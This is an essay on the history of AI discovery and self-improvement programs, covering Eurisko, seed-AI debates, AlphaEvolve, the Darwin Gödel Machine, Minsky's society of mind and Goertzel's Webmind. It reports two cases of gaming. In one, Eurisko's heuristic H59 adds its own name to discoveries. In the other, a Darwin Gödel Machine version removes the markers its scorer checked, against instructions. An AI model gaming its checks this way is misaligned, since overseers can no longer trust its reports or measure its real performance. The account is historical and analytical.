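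Eurisko could also add slots itself. When it was designing circuits, the slot for a device's parts filled with dozens or even hundreds of entries, and a heuristic divided it into separate slots for gates, wires and so on. On average, the program added one kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. But Lenat had done most of the rearranging, and without it Eurisko could hardly have revised its heuristics.

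### A trillion credits' worth of warships

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of warships, and fleet design usually decided the battle. A ship had about 50 features with roughly ten possible values each, which makes about 10⁵⁰ possible designs, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships.

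Lenat entered 146 units by hand to describe the game. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to what the game's designers had calculated was best. Eurisko made changes to a fleet and simulated a battle, which took between 2 and 30 minutes. It then proposed rules that would have favoured the winning design and checked them against earlier battles. If several rules passed, it built new fleets to test them against one another. The first changes were random, but later ones followed the rules it had found, such as using more and smaller ships.

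One of these rules was to choose a value that is nearly extreme. The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. A typical opponent had about 20 giant ships. After one exchange of fire, the opponent had 15 ships left and Eurisko's fleet had 81. After two exchanges it was 11 against 70, after four it was 1 against 46, and the fifth ended the battle.

Eurisko found another useful design by accident. In one simulation, the only survivor of a very bad fleet was a lifeboat so small and agile that nothing could hit it. In the tournament, a losing player could leave such a boat in the front line while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs, then start the battle again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who did some calculations and surrendered without a fight.

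The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and banned repairs. Many of Eurisko's general heuristics still applied, and it designed an almost opposite fleet of very fast, mostly unarmoured ships, which also won. According to LessWrong's page on Eurisko, the organisers told Lenat they would cancel the tournament if he entered again, and he agreed not to.

Lenat admits that Eurisko found loopholes in the game and that few of them would be any use to a real navy. For example, when a hit killed some of a ship's crew, the rules cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Nobody else had noticed this, so Eurisko had made a real discovery about the rulebook.

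Lenat also took part in the search. By August 1982 Eurisko had used 1,300 hours of computer time on the game. After about every 12 of those hours, Lenat deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked, so he intervened roughly a hundred times. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent, though these figures are only his impression, and he thought neither could have won alone. He reports no run without his editing, so the tournaments don't show what Eurisko could do by itself.

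### Circuits, mathematics and Lisp

Eurisko also searched for three-dimensional microchip components. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) describes a loop in which the program generated a device, worked out its behaviour, compared that behaviour with functions it had on record, and rated the result. At first it assembled devices from small regions of semiconductor, and it quickly reinvented standard ones, including a common type of transistor, because they were short expressions in the language Lenat had given it.

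James Gibbons, an electronics professor at Stanford, thought the program should work with paths for electric current instead. After the change, heuristics about symmetry led to a device that performs two logical operations at once, OR and NAND, using only seven regions of material. OR gives "true" if at least one input is true, while NAND gives "true" unless both are. Lenat says about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. Gibbons thought the devices useful, and an expert's opinion is better evidence than winning a game through loopholes, although he was a member of the project.

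Eurisko did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 were interesting. Eleven of these were heuristics, including one to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before first using it. None was a powerful new rule specific to set theory or number theory.

Eurisko's work on Lisp comes closest to what Yudkowsky wanted from a seed AI. Lisp has a fast test for whether two items are the same object in memory and a slower one for whether they have the same contents. Eurisko tried putting the fast test at the start of the slow one. This made the slow test faster and exposed a small flaw in the version of Lisp Lenat was using. Eurisko also occasionally improved its own code by swapping one test for the other, but most of those swaps were useless or caused errors. Lenat had hoped it would also improve the code that controlled its main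 loop, but he reports that trying this "has always resulted in bugs".

### The heuristic that took the credit

One of Eurisko's first new heuristics, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat's team was excited but could not see what the heuristic was doing so well. They monitored it and found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

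Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics could alter any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually solved the problem by limiting self-revision, putting the safeguards in a small section of code that the rest of the program could not change.

AI researchers now call this reward hacking, meaning that a system gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. It could happen without any intent, because any rule that happened to raise its own rating, as H59 did, would survive and run more often. Another heuristic was to delete all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. Eurisko deleted that heuristic early, before it could remove many others.

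### Why did AM work?

Other researchers found it hard to tell from Lenat's papers what his programs had done. In January 1981 Daniel Bobrow, a computer scientist at Xerox, sent him comments on a paper about heuristics. He complained that it "reads like an ARPA proposal rather than a report of technical results" (Bobrow 1981, *Your Paper on Heuristics*). ARPA was the American military agency that funded much of AI.

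The best-known criticism came three years later, when Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, objected to AI researchers building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They chose AM as their example because its methods remained obscure despite its results. Researchers cannot reuse the part of a program that produced a discovery unless they can identify it.

Canonize, the heuristic that gave AM numbers, illustrates the problem. Lenat describes it as a way of finding a standard form for any kind of object. But Haase studied how it worked and found that it recognised only a few simple changes to lists and could do nothing further with the lists of Ts it produced. AM used it only once. Canonize was much less general than Lenat's description suggests, though this does not prove that he wrote it to produce numbers.

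In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, published in the same issue of the journal, Lenat and Brown (1984) wrote that they now thought AM had succeeded because Lisp could express mathematical ideas so briefly that small changes to the code often produced other mathematical ideas. This was a substantial concession, because it meant that AM's success came partly from a lucky match between a language and a subject. Lenat had already written that the success looked "much more like a fluke".

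By 1987 Lenat had a third explanation, that both AM and Eurisko had lacked common-sense knowledge, and this became his argument for building Cyc. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, notes that nobody had tested any of the three. He suggests a fourth, that AM's ways of combining concepts led to interesting mathematics so often that it hardly needed heuristics to guide it. As evidence, he cites a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, that applied a set of operators by brute force. It rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more, without altering the code of the starting concepts.

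Shen showed that a program can reach much of AM's mathematics without clever guidance, but not that AM did so. Each explanation fits some of AM's discoveries. AM got its test for equal size by loosening an existing definition, as Lenat and Brown's account would suggest, but it got the primes and Goldbach's conjecture by selecting and restricting concepts it already had.

Haase explained the stall by arguing that a discovery program must be able to use its discoveries as material for further ones, which Canonize could not do. AM also needed its new definitions to stay short enough to change, but they grew longer. Eurisko reduced this problem by adding slots, but someone still had to enter a large stock of concepts for each new subject. Ritchie (1991) notes in *Learning from am* that AM had attracted a great deal of attention but very little later research built on it.

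### A precedent and a warning

Yudkowsky used Eurisko as proof that a program could improve its own methods, and thought Lenat had been wrong to abandon it for Cyc. In *EURISKO article obtained* (Yudkowsky, 1999), posted on 7 December, he calls Eurisko the "current record holder in seed AI" and says it had held the record since 1982.

According to the same post, Yudkowsky had been looking for Lenat's 1982 paper since he was about fourteen and had only just obtained it, so his earlier opinions came from second-hand accounts. The next day he said that he did not have the 1983 article, in which Lenat divides the credit for the tournament and reports that Eurisko's changes to its control code always caused bugs.

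But by September 1999 Yudkowsky already had an explanation for Eurisko's failure. When people on a mailing list discussed a simple self-improving program by Mike Perry that had not got very far, he replied that it had failed for the same reason. He argued that such a program has a limited set of heuristics, which apply to a limited set of problems and can make a limited set of improvements. Once it has made them, the new heuristics may work faster, but "they can't improve in qualitatively new ways".

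A made-up example shows what he meant. Suppose a program's heuristics can find 20 improvements to its code, each of which makes it 10 per cent faster. With all 20, it runs about 6.7 times as fast (1.1²⁰). But if the faster version can only find the same 20 improvements, it can't speed itself up any further.

He thought that a seed AI needed three things that these programs lacked:

- **Scalability.** Extra speed should change the kind of thinking a system can do. He thought this was true of the chess computer Deep Blue, while Perry's program would only have reached the same results sooner.
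- **A difference between the improver and what it improves.** In Eurisko both were heuristics, and both were too simple. In his own design, the whole mind would work on one domdule at a time.
- **Generality.** The system would need enough specialized knowledge to see analogies with almost any process. He thought that this would take a great deal of code, and that a few simple, general rules would not be enough.

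Lenat's records support the main point. As Eurisko ran out of things to try in Traveller, its agenda for the game shrank until, after some days, the program merged it back into its agenda for games in general. But Yudkowsky's three requirements were guesses. Lenat had made Eurisko much better by dividing its code into smaller pieces, which is not one of the three.

Later warnings about Eurisko concerned its danger. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on Less Wrong, complained that nobody had reproduced Lenat's results and invited readers to write a new version. It also reported that half an hour of reading Lenat's papers had not been enough to work out the program's main loop. Yudkowsky opposed the project and said he was glad that the code was not public. He argued that a safe AI would need a precise theory of how to change itself, whereas Eurisko's approach was to combine whatever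 seemed to work. He called this "a path that leads to shattered planets, if it were followed far enough", though he did not think Eurisko had gone far enough. Others replied that secrecy would leave careful researchers no better informed than reckless ones, or that Eurisko was too primitive to worry about.

Late in 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, a programmer found source code for AM and Eurisko in a public archive of old files from Stanford's AI laboratory, and enthusiasts have since got a version of Eurisko running. Researchers can now see how the program chose its tasks and revised its rules. The code does not include the decisions Lenat made between runs, so researchers cannot use it to settle how much credit Eurisko deserves for the tournaments.

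### Language models that propose the changes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, returns to this method but uses language models to read a program and suggest changes. The system runs each new version, scores it automatically and keeps the better ones as starting points for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. *TurboEvolve* (2026) is one of several later attempts to make this kind of search faster and more reliable.

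Eurisko's changes worked only after Lenat had split his code into small, labelled pieces. A language model has learned from a huge amount of human code, so many of the changes it suggests make sense even in ordinary programs. Lenat had no such model in 1984 and probably could not have built one with the computers of the time, which weakens the claim that he was wrong to abandon Eurisko.

Yudkowsky's point about limited heuristics still applies in part. If the language model stays the same during a search, its knowledge limits what it can suggest. But the search can help to produce a better model. AlphaEvolve used Google's Gemini as one of the models that proposed changes, and it found a way to speed up one of the calculations used in training Gemini models. This cut their training time by about 1 per cent.

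The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is closer to Eurisko because it modifies itself. Researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI started with a simple programming agent, a language model with tools for editing and running code. The agent rewrote its own tools and instructions, and the researchers tested each new version. Its success rate on tasks from real software projects rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the code around it.

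The same researchers also saw something very like H59. They asked the system to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. Their scoring program detected these claims by looking for certain markers in the agent's output. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey that traces this research back to AM and Eurisko, says that current systems still lack reliable ways to judge their own changes. A matrix calculation is easy to check because anyone can multiply out the result. It is much harder to test whether a change has made a system better at research in general, or more honest. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) adds that an observer's impression of novelty is not enough, and recommends removing parts of the system to see whether the discovery still appears. Dietterich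 had said that AM's admirers never ran this kind of test.

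## Minsky's society of mind, complex systems and Webmind

Eurisko's heuristics all had the same format, and one main loop chose which to run. Marvin Minsky thought no single format or method was enough for a mind. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he proposed that a mind consists of a huge number of small processes of many kinds, none of them intelligent. Goertzel also wanted to make a mind out of small interacting parts, and Webmind was his attempt. But he and Minsky had different ideas about where the order in a mind comes from.

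### Agents that cannot think

In *Examining the Society of Mind*, Minsky's MIT colleague Singh (2003) traces the theory to a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s. The robot used a camera and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks. Its makers needed hundreds of small programs and found that no method worked well alone. The robot could rarely work out an object's shape from the camera image alone, so it also had to use knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. Marr drew the opposite lesson from Warrington's patients, who could see an object's shape without knowing what the object was for.

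Minsky called the small processes agents. In the *Prologue* to his book, he says that each can do only "some simple thing that needs no mind or thought at all", and that intelligence comes from joining them in the right ways.

One of Minsky's examples is Builder, which stacks blocks into a tower. Builder switches on Add, which switches on three more agents in turn. Find looks for a spare block, Get picks it up, and Put places it on the tower. These rely on still simpler agents, such as See, Grasp and Move. Builder seems from outside to know how to make towers, but it consists only of agents switching one another on, none of which has any knowledge of towers. Minsky called a process an "agent" when seen from outside and an "agency" when seen as a group of parts.

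Minsky thought that memory works through K-lines, which are agents that only switch on a particular set of other agents. When someone solves a problem, the mind forms a K-line to the agents that were active at the time. Switching it on later puts the mind back into roughly the same state, including the false starts as well as the solution. Recognising an apple also switches on a K-line, which puts the agencies for colour, shape and taste into the states that go with apples. Other agencies supply the price of apples and the places to find them. The meaning of "apple" is therefore spread over many agencies, unlike the bare tokens that Yudkowsky objected to.

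Minsky also divided the mind into an A-brain, which deals with the outside world, and a B-brain, which watches the A-brain. If Builder kept picking up a block and putting it back in the same place, the B-brain could notice the repetition and stop it without any information about blocks. Agents called censors prevent lines of thought that have led to trouble before. Minsky suggested that most of what people know might be knowledge of what not to do.

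Such simple agents would have trouble communicating, because an agent with very few states has little in common with any other. Minsky proposed several solutions. In one, agents share a bundle of wires that have no meaning at first, and each idea switches on a random selection of them. With 100 wires and 10 for each idea, there are about 17 trillion possible selections, and two random selections share only one wire on average. Other agents can gradually learn what to do when a certain selection is active.

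Hearsay II's procedures communicated through a shared blackboard, and in 1998 Yudkowsky recommended something similar to programmers. Singh doubts that a blackboard would work for thousands or millions of agents, because most of them could not interpret what the others posted, and those that could would often conflict. He thinks a large society would also need managers, which are agents with knowledge about which other agents to use and when.

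Few people tried to build what Minsky described. Singh blames this partly on the book, which presents the theory in fragments and leaves many details for others to supply. Newell's Soar went through a series of working versions, but it rests on a small set of basic mechanisms, which Minsky did not want. In *The St. Thomas Common Sense Symposium* (2004), Minsky, Singh and Sloman again rejected the search for a single unified theory and called for ways to combine many kinds of knowledge, inference and learning.

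O'Leary's small experiment in *Reuse and arbitration in diverse Societies of Mind* suggests that much depends on the rule for choosing between agents. Five agents controlled a simulated animal, which had to eat, drink, keep clean, avoid predators, find its way and mate. At each step the agents proposed actions and specified how long each could wait at most, and a simple priority rule chose one. The score was the number of times the animal mated before it died. In the standard world the five agents averaged 6.86, against 7.74 for the best rival program.

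In a version with less food, the five agents averaged only 4.18, while a program by the researcher Bryson averaged 8.17. Her method also divides behaviour into parts, but a dedicated central module chooses between them using priorities set by the designer. The programs differed in other ways too, so the rule for choosing may not account for the whole gap, but dividing the work among specialists was not enough to do well.

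### Self-production, selection and Peirce's law

Goertzel started from the study of complex systems, in which many simple parts interact and produce order that none of them has alone. He took one of his main ideas from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described living things as self-producing, or "autopoietic". A cell makes the molecules it is made of, so it persists even though its material keeps changing.

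Goertzel applied this to thoughts, using three agents as an example. Agents *a* and *b* together produce *c*, *b* and *c* produce *a*, and *a* and *c* produce *b*. Each agent lasts only a short time, but the group survives because any two can replace the third. The group can still die out, since one agent alone cannot rebuild the other two.

Goertzel thought that beliefs and feelings were groups of this kind. In *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997), he suggests that a belief can survive because it is useful or because its parts keep re-creating one another, and that many irrational beliefs depend mainly on the second. Someone who thinks the neighbours are plotting may take a friendly greeting as an attempt to hide the plot, so even evidence against the belief helps to maintain it. He admits that sensible beliefs sometimes have to survive in this way too, so the theory gives no way to tell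 good beliefs from bad ones.

In complex systems theory, a self-sustaining group is an attractor, a state or repeating series of states that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. A swinging pendulum, for example, eventually comes to rest at the bottom. Goertzel expected small attractors in the mind to join into larger ones.

He also used natural selection as a source of new ideas. Many people had suggested that ideas compete and evolve, and he thought the anthropologist Gregory Bateson had put it most eloquently. The difficulty was defining what makes an idea fit. If "fit" means only "likely to survive", then "survival of the fittest" means only that the survivors survive.

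Goertzel measured fitness by the patterns that appear when a thing and its surroundings are considered together, and that neither has alone. A camouflaged moth, for example, repeats the pattern of the bark it rests on. The surroundings of an idea are the other ideas near it in memory. An idea tends to stay where it is if it forms many patterns with them, and to move if it forms few. Goertzel concluded that the mind evolves by natural selection. His argument avoids circular reasoning only because he had already assumed that memory moves badly fitting ideas. An engineer can build a memory like that, but Goertzel gave no independent evidence that people have one.

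The rule for what happens from moment to moment came from the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles S. Peirce. He wrote that there is only one law of mind, which is that ideas spread and affect others that stand to them in "a peculiar relation of affectability". As they spread, they become weaker but more general. Goertzel restated this in modern terms, describing the mind as a network of memories in which each idea keeps acting on the ideas it is associated with.

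### The psynet model

The psynet model combines these ideas. In it, a mind is a system of agents that can change, create and destroy one another. Many of them recognize patterns in the world or in other agents. Goertzel called the agents "magicians" in his books of the 1990s, because they transform one another, and by 2001 he had settled on "actors". An early version of the model appears in his *Structure of Intelligence* (1993) as the "master network", a large network of programs that continually rewrite each other.

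Peirce's law becomes a rule that an agent passes some of its attention to agents that share its meaning. Goertzel defined the meaning of a thing as the set of all patterns associated with it. These include patterns in the thing itself, patterns that appear only when it is combined with something else, and things that occurred close to it in space and time. If *m*(*A*) is the meaning of *A*, then the meaning that *A* and *B* share is

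(number of patterns in both *m*(*A*) and *m*(*B*)) / (number of patterns in either).

Suppose *A* has 6 patterns, *B* has 4, and they have 2 in common. Together they have 6 + 4 − 2 = 8 different patterns, so the shared meaning is 2/8, or 0.25. It would be 1 if *A* and *B* had all their patterns in common and 0 if they had none.

A second formula measures emergence, the patterns that *A* and *B* have only in combination. If *A* and *B* together show 11 patterns, including the original 8, then 3 are new and the result is 3/8, or 0.375.

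A third formula is for one-way relations, such as the relation between "cat" and "animal". Goertzel divides the number of patterns in *A* by the number in either *A* or *B*, which gives 6/8. The same calculation for *B* gives 4/8. This is a poor measure of sharing, because if *A* and *B* had no patterns in common, there would be 10 in total and *A* would still score 6/10. Dividing the number of common patterns by the number in *A* would work better, since it gives 2/6 here and 0 when nothing is shared.

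Counting patterns is also harder than the examples suggest. Goertzel let a pattern belong to a meaning to a greater or lesser degree. He defined a pattern as a representation of something as something simpler, and he accepted that different minds would judge simplicity differently. So a programmer must choose a measure of simplicity before counting the patterns in, for example, a news story.

Goertzel claimed that in any working mind, the agents would organize themselves into a "dual network" that combines a hierarchy with a web of associations. In the hierarchy for vision, lines build up into shapes and shapes into scenes. A hierarchy can also work downward, as when a decision to throw a ball turns into commands to particular muscles. Memory shows the web of associations, since "cat" might lead to "milk" or to a particular sofa. He compared the dual network to a library catalogue that files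 each topic under a more general one and also lists related topics. The two structures have to match, so that topics filed together also have many associations with each other.

In *Chaotic Logic* (1994), Goertzel claimed that only a dual network can perform the tasks intelligence requires, and in 1997 he called the psynet "necessary and sufficient for mind". His evidence was that psychologists had found hierarchies in perception and movement, and associations in memory. This makes the dual network a reasonable guess about human minds, but it doesn't show that every possible mind must have one. He never managed to turn the theory into the rigorous mathematics that might have shown this.

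Goertzel derived the model's account of reasoning from forgetting. A mind with limited memory may keep the general fact that birds fly after losing most of its memories of particular birds. If it remembered enough birds, it could recall one falling out of the air. Otherwise, it has to reason that birds fly, that flying things can fall, and therefore that birds can fall. He called a pattern "grounded" to the extent that the mind still holds examples of it, so reasoning draws ungrounded conclusions from ungrounded facts.

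Short-term memory examines every possible combination of a few items. It has to be small because the number of combinations doubles with each new item. Seven items have 128 combinations, counting the empty one, and twenty have more than a million. Goertzel thought this might explain why people can keep only about seven things in mind, and why a machine of similar size would have a similar limit. The explanation depends on examining every combination, since a system that compared items only in pairs would need just 190 comparisons for twenty items.

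### Nodes, links and wanderers

The model does not specify which agents a programmer should write. Goertzel first tried to avoid choosing them. In 1994 he set up a "primordial soup" of small programs that transformed one another, hoping that intelligence would evolve from it, and by his own account he "failed miserably". A collaborator tried another version in 1997 and also failed. Goertzel concluded that he had confused the evolution of a species with the growth and learning of one individual. A baby's brain has a great deal of structure at birth, so he decided that an AI should start with some too.

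He and his colleagues therefore built Webmind from four general types of agent:

- **Nodes** stand for things such as a text, a series of share prices, a concept or a procedure.
- **Links** record relations between nodes, such as similarity or membership of a category.
- **Stimuli** carry attention along the links.
- **Wanderers** move from node to node, partly at random, and build new links.

By 2001 Webmind had about 100 specialized types of node and a dozen types of link. A wanderer compared two nodes' existing links to decide whether to add another. Webmind also had rules for drawing logical conclusions, based on Pei Wang's work.

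Attention determined how much computing time each node got. In a simplified example, a node with 40 units of attention to pass on and two links, with strengths of 0.25 and 0.75, passes 10 units to one neighbour and 30 to the other. Webmind also took account of how useful a node had recently been. It split and merged important nodes to make new ones and, as its version of natural selection, deleted unimportant ones.

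A question from a user shows how the parts worked together:

1. The program creates a node for the question.
2. The node sends out wanderers, which find related nodes and build links to them.
3. Activation spreads from the question through the network.
4. After a certain time, the program collects the most active nodes and returns them as its answer.

Goertzel also wanted Webmind to ground its words in its own experience of computers. It could learn from reading which words tend to occur with "two", but to ground the word it also had to connect "two" with cases in its own world, such as two users logged on at once. It could then use reasoning to apply what it had learned to things it would never encounter, such as two cats.

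Ideally each node would have had its own processor. Goertzel had tried a Cray supercomputer in Nevada, whose processors all had to do the same thing at once, and a more flexible machine in Australia that was very awkward to program. Goertzel and Goertzel explain that networks of ordinary PCs were by then outperforming such machines, so Webmind would run on PCs. The theory was supposed to be independent of hardware, but Goertzel admitted that Webmind would have been different "in almost every detail" on another kind of computer.

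### The project in April 2001

About 50 scientists and engineers worked on the AI at the project's peak. Goertzel reported that by the time the company closed, they had made all the parts fit together conceptually and had written much of the code. But version 0.5 was probably too slow, and needed too much memory, to run all of it. For the same reason, the team had not tested every process in realistic situations or in interesting combinations. This was a serious gap because Goertzel expected intelligence to come from the combination of processes.

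While redesigning the core of the program for speed, the team had two other problems to solve. One was how Webmind would acquire knowledge. Goertzel wanted it to learn mainly from experience, through an interface called Baby Webmind. Webmind's world would be a collection of computer files, and people would talk to it in a chat window and press buttons to reward or punish it. Its main goal would be its own happiness, which would rise when its users were happy, when it discovered something interesting and when someone pressed the reward button. To speed up its learning, people would also write common-sense facts for it in a formal language called KNOW, much as Lenat's team wrote facts for Cyc, but Goertzel meant this only as a supplement.

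The other problem was tuning Webmind's many numerical settings, such as how quickly attention faded, because they affected one another. If a program has 20 settings with three possible values each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, and trying one every second would take 110 years. Goertzel's team tuned each module separately and used the results as a starting point for the whole system. He said that these values were generally at least acceptable. This result was encouraging as engineering, but it fits poorly with his theory that the whole mind behaves in ways that nobody can find in the separate modules.

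The forecasts assumed that someone would soon provide new money:

| Goertzel's forecast in April 2001 | When |
|---|---|
| Baby Webmind's first moderately intelligent conversations | During 2002 |
| A complete first version, aware of what it is and able to learn from experience | In 18 to 24 months |
| A version able to rewrite its own source code | Within about two more years |
| The internet becomes a coherent intelligent system | Within 10 years |

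Goertzel expected the first version to be much less intelligent than people overall. Self-improvement would come later and would take a few years, rather than minutes, to produce superhuman intelligence. He thought Yudkowsky wanted to introduce self-modification too early, using it to reach the first fairly intelligent AI. He argued that a small program that modifies itself is easy to write but is closer to primitive artificial life than to a mind. An intelligent program would be so complicated that it would need a good education in computer science before it could improve itself. Eurisko's record supports this view, since its attempts to change its own control code always caused bugs.

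Webmind met none of these dates. By 2003 its successor, Novamente, had a 2,000-page design and about 50,000 lines of code, covering roughly a quarter of it. Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) lists two more systems in the same line, OpenCog from 2008 and then OpenCog Hyperon. He says people have used each system in practical applications of narrow AI, but that is a much smaller achievement than he forecast in 2001.

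### Designed order and emergent order

Webmind's agents look very much like Minsky's, but Goertzel's writings don't indicate that he borrowed them. In his 2001 account, he names Peirce, Nietzsche and Leibniz as inspirations for the psynet model and does not mention Minsky. His 2003 paper *Mindplexes* cites the society of mind only in passing, as one way of seeing a person's mind as a collective. He adds that in a healthy mind the whole dominates the agents.

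Goertzel's later remarks on Minsky are mostly disagreements. In 2004 he objected to Minsky's advice to make theories of the mind as complex as possible until people understand human intelligence, so as not to leave anything out. He said it reminded him of his mistakes at Webmind, where the theory had become too complex and the software too large to maintain and tune. In *Ben Goertzel*, an interview from after 2006, he attributes to Minsky and the computer designer Danny Hillis the view that intelligence is "a lot of little things", and doubts that anyone could build general AI by solving many small problems and joining the solutions. Goertzel knew Minsky's theory, but there is no documented evidence that the resemblance comes from borrowing.

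Minsky and Goertzel both thought that a mind needs specialists, and both used the word "emerge", but they disagreed about what organizes the specialists. In 1977 Minsky wrote that a coherent personality emerges from the interactions of agents "under elaborate genetic control", not from any clear and simple principle. In his theory, evolution supplies the first agencies, and learning and teaching add managers, censors and K-lines. An engineer building such a mind would have to provide for each kind. Goertzel expected to design the types of agent and a general law of attention, after which the most important structures, the dual network and the self, would form by themselves.

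He suggested testing this by deleting the node for an abstract category and seeing whether the rest of the network produced something similar again. He expected that it would, but did not report trying it.

Yudkowsky was closer to Minsky on this question, because he expected every layer of a mind to need its own design. His later complaint about "complexity" also applies to "emergence", which explains nothing unless the theorist specifies which parts and rules produce which result. Goertzel's psynet model has rules, but he called them far too abstract to lead directly to a particular program.

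Webmind's design gives Yudkowsky some support. The self was supposed to emerge, but every Webmind came with a node for it. Programmers also supplied separate link types for categories and similarity, and the program derived category links from similarity links. Both halves of the dual network, and part of the match between them, were therefore built in. Even if Webmind had run well and shown a dual network, this would have been weak evidence that such a network forms by itself.

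After Webmind, Goertzel moved further towards emergence. He wanted Novamente to have the simplest design that could produce the full range of a mind's abilities. Goertzel (2007) still cited his attention to emergent structures, such as self and reflective awareness, as what set his approach apart.

Reschke, reviewing *Creating Internet Intelligence*, Goertzel's book on Webmind, praised its explanation of emergence as clear and not too technical, but found that some parts of the book seemed "stuck together". He also thought that Goertzel mentioned evolution often without ever discussing it properly, and wanted to know what would happen when people combined separate programs, or whole artificial minds, into new ones. The complaint about evolution is important because selection among agents was supposed to be the creative force in the psynet model.

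Engineers have since built societies in which each agent is a complete language model. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues borrowed Minsky's phrase for an experiment in which several copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on simple arithmetic rose from 67 to about 82 per cent. In 2024 Andries Smit and colleagues found that such debates did not reliably beat asking a model the same question several times and combining its answers, so some of the benefit may come from the extra attempts rather than the discussion.

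In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues published a broader comparison of 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing the agents. On a financial task that the agents could divide among themselves, a group with a central coordinator scored about 81 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of group scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent.

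These results suggest that a group's organization matters at least as much as its members, and that capable agents do not organize themselves well just by talking to each other. This supports Minsky's use of managers over Goertzel's hope that order would form by itself. But the experiments cannot show whether mindless agents could together form a mind, because every member of these groups could already reason and use language.

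## Why neural networks and statistical learning had a small part

The language models in those experiments are neural networks that learned from text. Yudkowsky and Goertzel knew about neural networks and statistical methods for language, but gave both only minor roles in larger designs.

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving more weight to those from stronger connections, and passes on a result. In the most common training method, back-propagation, a program compares the network's output with the correct answer, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce the error. Statistical learning is the broader practice of estimating from data how likely something is, such as how likely a particular word is to come next in a sentence.

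### Pattern-catchers

The list of contents that Yudkowsky posted for his first blueprint on 7 September 1998 included no section on neural networks. By 10 September he had added one, called "Pattern-catchers: Neural networks and evolutionary programming". Evolutionary programming makes many random variants of a program, keeps the best, varies those, and repeats the process. Yudkowsky meant to use both methods for limited jobs, such as supplying intuitions or helping to form symbols.

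Yudkowsky did not want to evolve a whole AI. Evolution needs a large population, so each member has to be small. He doubted that anyone would have the computing power to run a thousand evolving seed AIs before someone built one that improved itself. In another post that day, he said that designers should use neural networks only "as a last resort", because a mind made that way would be no easier to untangle than a human one.

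By 2002 Yudkowsky was calling neural networks and evolutionary programs generically intelligent but not generally intelligent. A generic method can learn many tasks, but only one at a time. An engineer might use the same training program to make one network that reads handwriting and another that predicts share prices, but neither network could help with the other's task. A general intelligence is a single mind that can learn both tasks and use what it learned from one in the other.

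He added that a generic method works on any problem where small changes lead gradually to a solution, given enough computing power. More computing power therefore brings more problems within reach.

Webmind used a version of neural-network mathematics to spread attention among its nodes. It also used evolution to learn "schemas", small programs for perceiving, acting and thinking. It would pick pairs of schemas that had served similar goals in similar situations, swap parts between them and make random changes. According to Goertzel, this learning took more computing power than anything else in the system. He planned to send the work to thousands or even millions of ordinary computers over the internet.

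Goertzel also considered two rival projects based on learning. Artificial Intelligence Enterprises, an Israeli company, was building a conversation program, and his former colleague Jason Hutchens ran its engineering. Goertzel called the project intriguing, but noted that the team was very small and worked on statistical language learning instead of "deep cognition, semantics, and so forth". The other project, by Hugo de Garis and Katsunori Shimohara, used chips with rewirable circuits to evolve neural networks at high speed. Goertzel thought the machine might make a useful part for Webmind, but said its makers had no clear account of how it would produce intelligence.

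His criticism of de Garis has held up, since the machine never led to a mind. His reason for passing over Hutchens's company no longer holds, because engineers later got much of the missing semantics from statistical learning on a far larger scale.

### What learned systems could do by 2002

Neural networks already had commercial uses. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues described a system that read several million bank cheques a day. Their best-known network for recognising digits had about 60,000 adjustable parameters. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon had learned backgammon in the early 1990s by playing against itself, and came close to the level of the best human players. Goertzel's *How the Brain Does It*, a draft from 1999 or later, mentions networks that learned to read words aloud.

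Statistical methods were also doing well with language. People could buy dictation programs, and researchers at IBM had built a translation system that learned from the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament. To predict the next word, such systems typically counted how often each word followed the two before it. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word sequences, so most never appear in the training text. In 2000 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues reduced this problem with a neural network that learned to treat similar words similarly, an early form of today's language models.

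A few people outside the universities had related ideas. Rising's notes of July 2001 start from a 1951 paper by Claude Shannon on how well people predict text. Rising argued that a program that could predict human behaviour as well as a person does could also predict its own behaviour, and would then be conscious. He wanted to evolve such a program instead of choosing its structure in advance. The step from prediction to consciousness is doubtful, but engineers later used the task he had picked to train language models.

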